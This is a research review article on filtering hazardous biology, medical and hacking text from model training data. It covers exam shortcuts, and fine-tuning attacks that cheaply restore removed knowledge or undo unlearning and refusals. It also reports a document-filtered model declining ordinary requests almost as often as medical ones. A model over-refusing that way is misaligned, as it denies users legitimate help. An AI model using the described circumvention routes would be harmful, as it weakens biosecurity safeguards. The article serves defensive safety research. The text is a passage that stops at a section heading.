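WMDP-Bio, the biology exam EleutherAI used, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing earns 25%, but EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, probably because it takes more words to state a correct answer precisely than to make up a wrong one. Three existing language models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time when they were shown the answer options without the questions. A filtered model could therefore score far above 25% without knowing any biology, which would make the filter look less effective than it is.

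EleutherAI made two new versions of the exam. The "robust" version drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which leaves 868. In the "cloze" version, the model never sees the options side by side. EleutherAI put each option after the question separately, measured how probable the model found it, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the full list, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option.

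The table shows how EleutherAI's models did on these tests and on four general ones.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, the 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
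| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday scenes) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models score at about chance on the cloze version, but nine or ten points above chance on the robust questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25%)/75%. By this formula, the unfiltered model knew 24% of the answers to the robust questions and the model with the strong filter knew 14%. On the cloze version, the figures are 15% and zero. So the strong filter removed two-fifths of the knowledge as measured by the robust questions, and all of it as measured by the cloze version.

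Neither test is obviously the right one. The robust questions may still contain shortcuts that at least one of the three models missed. The cloze version is harder, and a model with a vague idea of the answer might recognise it in a list but fail to rank it first without one. The model's actual knowledge is probably somewhere between what the two tests suggest.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-like documents, so the model had less practice with the format. EleutherAI tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so missing knowledge explains the gap better than unfamiliarity with the format.

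Prompts designed to recover the knowledge didn't work either, at least on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking resisted better than filtering when the prompt included 16 solved questions as examples. Filtering did better on average against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out the answers.

### The arithmetic behind "33%"

Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect than its headline figure suggests. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. Chen and colleagues got 33% by first subtracting the 25% that a model would earn by guessing:

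(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing is reasonable, since no filter can be expected to push a model below that. But the remaining leads are small, so small errors in either model's accuracy can change the estimated reduction a lot. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points either way for each accuracy. Within those margins, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

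By the formula for k, the unfiltered model knew just under 12% of the answers and the filtered one just under 8%. So the model had little knowledge to lose, and Anthropic's filter removed only 33% of it. On the full WMDP-Bio exam, the same calculation gives a 46% reduction for EleutherAI's strong filter and 42% for its weak one. Both reductions are somewhat larger than Anthropic's, but the models differed, and the questions probably did too.

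Chen and colleagues also used WMDP questions, but they don't report removing the guessable ones, so some of the filtered model's remaining 5.8 points may reflect test-taking skill. If so, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Very small models do badly on exams with or without a filter, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* relies mainly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. A model that knows medicine has a low loss on medical papers. Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on such papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. They call the ratio of the filtered model's computation to the unfiltered model's the compute slowdown.

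Among the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, the one trained after whole documents were filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When individual tokens were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

Rathi and Radford increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. This lets us convert the slowdowns into model sizes. A 30-fold slowdown puts the 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown puts it level with one of about 22 million. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, but its exact value matters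 less than the gap between the two methods.

The slowdown grew with model size because extra computation taught the filtered models less medicine than it taught the unfiltered ones. Let C be the computation used in training. The loss of unfiltered models on medical text falls roughly as A·C^(−a), and that of filtered models as B·C^(−b), where A, B, a and b are constants. If an unfiltered model needs computation C₀ to match a filtered model trained with C, then setting the two losses equal gives

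C / C₀ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Rathi and Radford found that b was smaller than a, so the exponent on C is positive and the slowdown increases with C. If b were half of a, a hundredfold increase in computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. As the corpus grows, an unfiltered model is trained on more medical text, while a filtered one is trained only on the medical text that the classifier missed.

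A high loss doesn't prove that a model is useless to someone asking questions, so Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models two medical exams, one for entrance to Indian medical schools and one for licensing US doctors. The filtered models scored around chance on both. Exam scores barely differed between models with a 30-fold slowdown and those with a 7,000-fold one, but the quality of written answers did. Token filtering made answers to common health questions 10 to 20 times less correct, as judged by another language model, while document filtering did less damage.

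Some of the answers show how the filtered models fail. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also talked about food but named the wrong microbes. One of the token-filtered models blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the same model said that a cold means temperatures below freezing.

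### Why halving the biology did so little

A test of OpenAI's gpt-oss seems to contradict these results. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining corpus by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They first removed both models' refusals in the same way, so that neither would lose points by declining to answer. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models had similar scores.

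Halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly all of the dangerous text in it, because the same fact usually appears in many documents. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes half of the dataset at random, the chance that all ten disappear is one in 1,024. A filter that catches 98% of such documents, with independent errors, removes all ten 82% of the time. If the fact appears in a hundred documents, the same filter has only a 13% chance of removing them all.

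Removing half the biology from a model's training data should cause a compute slowdown of less than twofold. Training the model for half as long would also halve the biology it reads, but it would halve everything else too, so it should do more harm. Rathi and Radford's filters achieved slowdowns of 30-fold and 7,000-fold. A twofold difference could easily go unnoticed between two models that also differ in other ways.

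The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous material. The only difference Wallace and colleagues describe between the models' data is the halved datasets, and it is unclear whether o4-mini's data went through a similar filter. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but they mainly tested the halving. They also see a possible benefit, since an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

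A more recent case involves hacking and a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

However, this may not be a case of pretraining filtering. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes from the size of the two models that Moonshot built the new one on its predecessor's base and mainly changed the post-training. If so, the removal could not have affected what the base model had already learned about hacking.

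### What legitimate users lose

Filtering does little harm to general ability. EleutherAI's model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU with the strong filter and almost no lower with the weak one. Differences this small may well be noise. On LAMBADA, the model with the weak filter scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one, and removing biology would not obviously cause that. Elsewhere in the paper, EleutherAI gives the unfiltered model's score as 52% rather than 47%, so most of the apparent improvement may not be real.

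Filtering is more likely to harm a model's knowledge of subjects close to the filtered one. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant loss in those subjects or in their tests of prose, code and general knowledge. The mathematics results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

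These results are encouraging for a student who wants help with school biology, but they are much weaker evidence about what a virologist would lose. EleutherAI left virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Some of the questions in WMDP-Bio are about viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A lower score on these questions counts as a success for the filter, even though it is also a loss for anyone who wanted to use the model for vaccine research or gene therapy.

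A wrong answer may also be worse for a user than no answer. The medical models often replied in fluent, confident sentences that were completely false, and a worried patient might not notice. A developer could train the model to decline such questions, but the model has to recognise them. Rathi and Radford gave their filtered models and an unfiltered model the same refusal training. The token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more questions on other subjects. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

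The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than understanding medicine. This would also explain why smaller models trained with token filtering could still separate medical text from other text but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would probably struggle to get such a model to discuss one branch of a filtered subject and refuse another.

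Multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to both the benefits and the drawbacks of filtering. They mostly measure recall, but scientists and attackers may both want help planning an experiment or working out why one failed. EleutherAI also acknowledges that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. Its unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right, so few scientists would have relied on it anyway, whereas a much more capable model has more useful knowledge to lose.

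### Can a filter be precise enough for the most capable models?

Researchers who have tried data filtering disagree about its effects. Sceptics say that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect on what models could do in those areas, and that broader filters gave mixed results. They argue that making a highly capable model truly unhelpful for making such weapons would mean removing a lot of ordinary chemistry and biology, which could harm medicine and other life sciences more than it reduced risk. A model that generalises well may also fill a small gap in its knowledge by drawing on related science.

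Supporters reply that the sceptics haven't published enough detail to judge these results. The results depend on how good the filters were, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real laboratory work, and what the developer put in place of the removed text. Supporters have found that adding harmless biology in its place prevents much of the damage to neighbouring subjects. They also point to EleutherAI's models as evidence that even a fairly simple filter can remove most of the proxy knowledge and leave college-level biology largely intact.

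The two sides also weigh the drawbacks of filtering differently. Rathi and Radford propose reserving an unfiltered version of a closed model for trusted users. Most users would then lose little if only a few specialists need the dangerous knowledge.

The sceptics are mainly concerned with closed models, which have other safeguards. An imperfect data filter matters more for an open-weight model, and its developer could reasonably accept a loss of useful biology knowledge that would make no sense for a company with input and output filters.

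Rathi and Radford found that their filters became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, which supports the case for filtering. They warn that this trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

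## How much fine-tuning does it take to put the missing knowledge back?

A filtered model may have almost no knowledge of a dangerous subject when its developer publishes it, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to add that knowledge. Researchers have tried this with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, filtered models were still behind an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, while in another, a filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as catching up.

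### Tokens, computation and money

To measure how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the filtered subject, the simplest approach is to count the tokens it processes during fine-tuning, including repeats.

Tokens alone don't show how much work the chips have to do, because each token takes more computation in a larger model. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

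where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about ten times as much computation to read the same text.

The cost of recovering the knowledge includes renting the chips, finding or writing the text, and paying for any expertise the attacker lacks. This can be expensive even when the fine-tuning takes few tokens. A few pages that only a handful of specialists could write would take seconds to train on but might be very expensive to obtain.

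### 305 million tokens of biology

EleutherAI attacked its filtered models by fine-tuning them on almost ideal material, the 24,453 papers it had used as examples of what to filter out. These included the papers behind the questions in its biology exam. Each model was trained on the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, and EleutherAI ran the attack four times. The earlier tests of this kind that it lists ran for at most 3,000 steps.

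Under the same attack, an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking returned to its unprotected level of performance after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models improved much more slowly. They finished "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's summary, and the experiment's lead author, O'Brien, described their performance as "still well below the no-filtering baseline" in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*.

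EleutherAI stopped its experiment at 305 million tokens and reported that the filtered models had not caught up. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which found that little fine-tuning is enough to restore protein models, nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that up to 305 million tokens recover the lost performance.

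The two descriptions may rest on different comparisons. EleutherAI also fine-tuned the unfiltered model on the same 24,453 biology papers, which can improve that model too. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model as it was released and still trail the fine-tuned version. Matching the released model would be enough for an attacker who only wants its original ability, but comparing the two models after the same fine-tuning is a better test of whether filtering leaves a lasting gap.

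Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, even in attacks as long as this one. Someone who wants to undo filtering has to find text about the missing subject.

### What the exam scores may hide

A model's exam score can rise without the model learning more biology. EleutherAI found this when it tried to strengthen its filter by teaching the models falsehoods. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the biology papers with incorrect content, and mixed the rewrites into the last stage of pretraining. One set of rewrites contained subtle errors that a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other was full of irrelevant school biology.

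EleutherAI expected training on the false papers to hold the scores down, but it often raised them. False papers shouldn't be able to teach correct answers, so EleutherAI suspects they made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit shortcuts in the exam. Real papers could have the same effect, so some of the filtered models' improvement in the fine-tuning test may have come from familiarity rather than recovered knowledge.

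EleutherAI's test may also overstate the protection. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested EleutherAI's models in much shorter runs. They found that the unfiltered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse although neither model's starting knowledge had changed, so missing information cannot fully explain the gap. EleutherAI itself says that other attacks would probably work better than the ones it tried.

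### How filtering compares with unlearning

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured recovery by loss instead of exam scores. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared these with an unfiltered model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that fills a model's processing of a subject with noise.

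Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, one trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model. One that saw the medical tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them needed three times as many, and one trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

The figure of 13 therefore applies to removing individual tokens. EleutherAI removed whole documents, and on Rathi and Radford's measure that kind of filter was barely better than unlearning. Recovery took almost nine times as much fine-tuning after removing tokens as after removing documents, presumably because the document filter left more medical text scattered through the training data.

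At the start of the attack, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. This fits the earlier evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and it means a model's score before an attack is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to put the knowledge back.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the missing knowledge. That share fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size.

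### Recovery in 100,000 tokens

Glarou and Jaggi used nearly the same test and found that it took much less fine-tuning to recover the missing knowledge. They removed the 20% of the text that was most medical, then trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. In a sample of labelled documents, this filter caught 99% of the medical ones. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and recorded when each could predict unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

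The largest model regained the missing knowledge after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), or about three updates of the weights. At the speed EleutherAI's chips reached during pretraining, this would take one chip about a second. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 230,000 tokens, and one that combined document filtering with RMU needed 150,000.

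Glarou and Jaggi included plain filtering as a baseline for their own training method, which was much harder to undo. They searched for the most effective fine-tuning settings for each model, so the low figure isn't due to one lucky setup. They averaged the figure over three fine-tuning runs, though they pretrained each model only once.

The table shows these results alongside those from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which gave every model the same small amount of fine-tuning and measured how much each model improved.

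| Experiment | Missing subject | Largest model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Score on a biology exam | 305 million tokens | Improved but stayed behind the unfiltered model |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical papers | 1.5 times (documents removed) or 13 times (tokens removed) what an unlearned model needed | Matched the unfiltered model |
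| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens (documents removed) or 0.23 million (tokens removed) | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Roland and colleagues | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | 5 billion | Loss on text about each subject | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Larger models recovered less |

### Why the results are so far apart

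Predicting text about a subject is easier than answering questions about it. Suppose someone fine-tunes the chess-free model on a chess book. Within a few pages, the model can learn that "knight" and "castled" are common words and that moves look like "e4" or "Nf3". Its loss on chess books drops sharply, but it may still be unable to give the first moves of the Sicilian Defence, so an exam on openings would show little progress.

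The choice of test matters a lot in Glarou and Jaggi's measurements. Before fine-tuning, their largest document-filtered model had a loss on medical papers only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the unfiltered model gave the correct token about 23% more probability on average (e^0.21 ≈ 1.23). On the correct answers to medical questions, the gap was 1.27, or about 3.6 times the probability per token. The figure of 0.10 million tokens is for closing the small gap on papers, and the larger gap on answers may well take longer to close.

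The unfiltered model's loss was also easy to match. That model had learned from educational web pages and received no fine-tuning on journal articles, while the filtered model was fine-tuned on the same kind of text as the test. A model can lower its loss by learning the style of medical papers, including their abbreviations and standard sections, without learning much new medicine. The filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered one while still knowing less. Rathi and Radford's test has the same weakness.

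Roland and colleagues largely avoided this problem. Their unfiltered models had trained on text from the same sources as the test, but both the filtered and unfiltered models had trained on general scientific papers prepared in the same way, so a filtered model had less to gain from learning the style. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on about half a million tokens for each missing subject. That is five times what Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed, but it closed less and less of the gap as model size increased.

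Roland and colleagues point out that a fixed sample makes up a smaller share of the training text as models grow, so it should have less effect. They also expect a much larger sample to bring back part of the missing ability. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, so the exact values at those sizes are uncertain.

Model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed in two opposing ways. A larger unfiltered model learns more about the subject, so the filtered one has more to learn to match it. But larger models also learn more from each example. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, these effects roughly cancelled out for document filtering. The smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning, and one nine times as large needed 0.10 million. As a share of the pretraining text, the amount fell by a factor of about twelve. EleutherAI's models were larger still and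 were trained on more than 25 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's largest, so the unfiltered version had probably learned many more specialised facts for a filtered one to match.

The effect of the filter's breadth is harder to assess. Medicine is a much larger subject than the biology EleutherAI removed, so it could take longer to restore, but a broad subject also overlaps with much of what a developer keeps. Glarou and Jaggi kept text on public health, psychiatry, veterinary medicine and most of biology, all of which share vocabulary with medicine and would help a model predict medical papers. Knowing about cattle diseases helps less with an exam question about a particular mutation in a particular virus. EleutherAI's models were trained on each paper twice, so a fact that appeared in only one paper came up only twice.

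Exam scores are probably the better of the two measures, because an attacker wants correct and useful answers. But a model might match an unfiltered one on either measure well before or well after it became useful to someone planning an attack.

### What 305 million tokens cost

EleutherAI's long attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion used to pretrain the same models. Because the model size was the same in both cases, the attack also took only about 0.055% of the computation used in pretraining.

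*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such run costs about $50. EleutherAI reported 17 hours on two high-end chips, which the paper interprets as the total for all four runs. Each run then takes close to 10 chip-hours, at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. EleutherAI's pretraining figures lead to a similar estimate. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, which would cost about $78,000 at the same rate, and 0.055% of that time is 8.7 chip-hours, or $43.

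The filtered models didn't catch up, so the $50 attempt only partly succeeded. A run ten times as long would still cost only about $500, as would a run of the original length on a model ten times as large. But the longer run might not help much if the attacker had no new text and had to repeat the same papers.

These prices don't include the text or the attacker's time, and the $50 estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. But they are low enough that computation isn't a serious barrier, at least for models of this size. Filtering is still harder to undo than refusals or unlearning, which a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse, but it raises the attacker's computing costs only from pennies to tens of dollars.

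### Is the data harder to get than the computing?

EleutherAI agrees that computation won't stop anyone, since someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. It expects the main obstacle to be high-quality data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and EleutherAI suggests that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Real weapons knowledge may be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy for it.

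An attacker needs more complete fine-tuning data for a model that never learned the subject than for one that was trained to forget it. Deeb and Roger found that retraining an unlearned model on some of its missing facts brought back others that weren't in the retraining data. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so the fine-tuning text has to contain the missing facts or enough information to work them out.

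However, the $200,000 is a poor estimate of what that text would cost. It also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the benchmark covers subjects other than biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the work was in choosing existing papers.

The same problem applies to filtering in general. A developer can only remove text that is in its corpus, and most of that text usually comes from the public web, so an attacker can probably find it too. The attacker still has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions and judge which are reliable. Developers therefore have a good reason not to publish the text they remove, since doing so would save an attacker much of the sorting.

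How much of an obstacle this is depends on how much text the attacker needs. The papers in EleutherAI's collection average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. If 16 papers were enough to restore dangerous knowledge, data would hardly be an obstacle. But EleutherAI's exam results suggest that even 24,453 well-chosen papers may not be enough. EleutherAI says that the relationship between the effort put into a dangerous dataset and its effect on a model is not well understood.

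Collecting the data would be hardest for people with little expertise, who also stand to gain most from a model's help, because they would struggle to choose the right documents or notice what was missing. EleutherAI claims only that filtering provides resistance, not that it would withstand any amount of good data. It hopes this is enough against "data-scarce actors", a description that doesn't fit a government weapons programme or a group of trained biologists. If one capable group restored a model's missing knowledge and published the model, nobody else would have to collect the data.

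### Could a stronger AI model supply the text?

Language models already produce training text in large quantities. Using them to rewrite papers in other forms, as EleutherAI did to train its filter, can expand a small collection with little effort and present the same fact in several ways, which might help a model learn it. But rewriting adds no facts that weren't in the originals, so it wouldn't fill gaps in an attacker's collection.

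Filling those gaps would take a model that can produce the missing material and does so when asked. Refusals, output filters and staff who can watch for suspicious use make it harder to extract a large dataset from the strongest closed models. An unfiltered open-weight model without refusals has none of these protections. Anthropic's researchers used a model without refusals to write harmful examples for their filter, so the approach works for some purposes.

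The attacker would still have to know whether the AI-written text was right. EleutherAI's false papers often raised exam scores, so a better score would not show that the model had learned correct biology from the text. The attacker might not discover errors in a dangerous procedure until someone tried to follow it. Checking the text takes the kind of expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model. More accurate AI models would reduce this problem and could make EleutherAI's 2025 cost estimate outdated.

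An attacker who already has a cooperative model with the dangerous knowledge can ask it for help. Transferring that knowledge to a filtered model makes sense mainly if the filtered model is much better at something else, such as planning experiments or working out why they failed. The data bottleneck therefore matters most when a developer releases a filtered model that is much more capable than every unfiltered model an attacker can download.

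## What happened when biological models were trained without virus data?

To restore a language model's missing knowledge, an attacker has to find suitable text and judge how reliable it is. For models trained on proteins and DNA, most of the missing data are in public databases, already labelled by species. Developers have still relied mainly on filtering to keep these models from learning about dangerous viruses. Filtering weakens the models, but in the most thorough study so far, fine-tuning undid nearly all of the effect for less than $80.

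### Models that read proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. They write DNA the same way, with four letters. Language models can learn from these strings much as they learn from text. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learns by predicting the next DNA letter, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. The ESM family of protein models learns by filling in letters hidden during training.

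Evolution tends to weed out changes that stop a protein from working, so a model that has learned which sequences survive can estimate how harmful a mutation is from how improbable it makes the sequence. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used this method to predict which mutations cause disease in humans. Such models can also write new sequences. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, used its models to design proteins that bind to targets involved in cancer, and confirmed in the laboratory that many of them worked. The worry is that a model with similar skill at human viruses could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

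Most developers of biological models let anyone download them. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data so that other scientists could examine the model and build on it. Scientists often fine-tune a general model for a specialised question, which is easiest if they have the weights. Biological models are also small compared with the leading chatbots, so they are easy to share and run. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times, according to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's update on the model's first year.

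### Why developers left out viruses

Refusal training is poorly suited to a genome model, which continues DNA sequences rather than holding a conversation. Filtering the training data suits it better, and is easier than filtering web text. EleutherAI had to train a classifier to recognise dangerous biology, but the developer of a biological model can exclude most viruses by their labels.

Brixi and colleagues trained their model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. EvolutionaryScale applied a similar filter to the training data for its protein model, ESM3-open. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

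Evo 2's filter seemed to work. The model was bad at predicting the excluded viruses' DNA, and its estimates of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. When Brixi and colleagues tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. But they warned that further training for a specific task might get around the filter.

Biohub's page for ESMC, a protein model released in 2026, does not mention removing viruses from the training data. It describes misuse tests before release and restrictions on work with controlled pathogens and toxins, which software enforces only on Biohub's website.

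### Retraining Evo 2

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo Evo 2's filter. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on all but one of the species in a genus, a group of closely related species. In both genera they tried, the model learned to predict the missing species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. This took at most 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one high-end chip.

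More distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus and fine-tuned the model on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) on the missing genus by about 20% in one family. The model still did worse on that genus than on harmless DNA. In a second family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. This suggests that a developer gains little by removing one species and keeping its close relatives, but that removing a whole genus leaves a gap that fine-tuning on related genera doesn't readily fill.

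A model that can predict a virus's DNA may not be able to predict what its mutations do, so Wei and colleagues compared the model's estimates with 16 sets of laboratory measurements on proteins from human viruses. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the measurements and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116 at $4 an hour, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, an older protein model whose training data included viruses. However, other protein models are better than ESM-2 at this task, and Wei and colleagues stress that the correlations remain modest.

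Wei and colleagues got almost the same result without changing Evo 2's weights. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a mutation's measured effect from the model's internal activity. They fitted it on less than 4% of the measurements, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with the rest. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 had picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter, which is plausible because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others.

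However, the probe also learned from the measurements, which covered the same proteins as the test. When Wei and colleagues fitted a probe to a Llama model trained on ordinary text instead of DNA, the probe still reached about 0.10. Much of the 0.159 may therefore not come from what Evo 2 learned in pretraining.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human viruses. They fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria, to see how much any extra training on viruses would help. A model that guesses at random among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses held out for testing, Evo 2 started at 3.83, only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses lowered this to 3.55 and fine-tuning on bacterial viruses lowered it to 3.73, but the difference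 between the two was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was probably specific to those genomes.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned Evo 2 could tell which mutations had a particular medically important effect in a virus it had never seen. Given one mutation with the effect and one without, it ranked them correctly 59% of the time. The original model and the copy trained on bacterial viruses did no better than the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning therefore restored some ability, but an existing specialised tool did much better, at about 80%. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do, because they had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once.

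### What an unfiltered twin adds

Neither team could tell how much of the missing ability had come back, because they had no version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included. A correlation of 0.164 might be close to the best such a model could achieve, or far below it. The filter may also not be the main reason for the low starting score, because an unfiltered Evo 2 might have done badly too if viruses are hard to model.

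*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, solves this problem by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered twin of the same size, trained for the same number of steps. The researchers, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained ESM-2-type models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The difference between the twins shows what the filter removed, and the filtered model has recovered when it matches the unfiltered twin's score.

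The researchers used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the training entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, about 4.8%. For models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

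The filters did more damage to larger models' performance on viral proteins. In predicting the effects of mutations in these proteins, they made no significant difference up to 150 million parameters, but lowered the rank correlation by 0.068 at 650 million and by 0.124 at 3 billion. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 for the unfiltered models and 0.231 for the filtered ones. The filtered models were also worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, though at the largest size they were slightly better at this for other proteins.

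Most of the drop in performance came from a few viruses. In the largest model, one viral family accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase in loss, and it was also the family the unfiltered model predicted best. Mutation prediction barely changed for some other families. Filtering can't remove an ability the model wouldn't have learned anyway, and without the unfiltered model for comparison, low scores on those families would have suggested that the filter had worked.

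### Full recovery for less than $80

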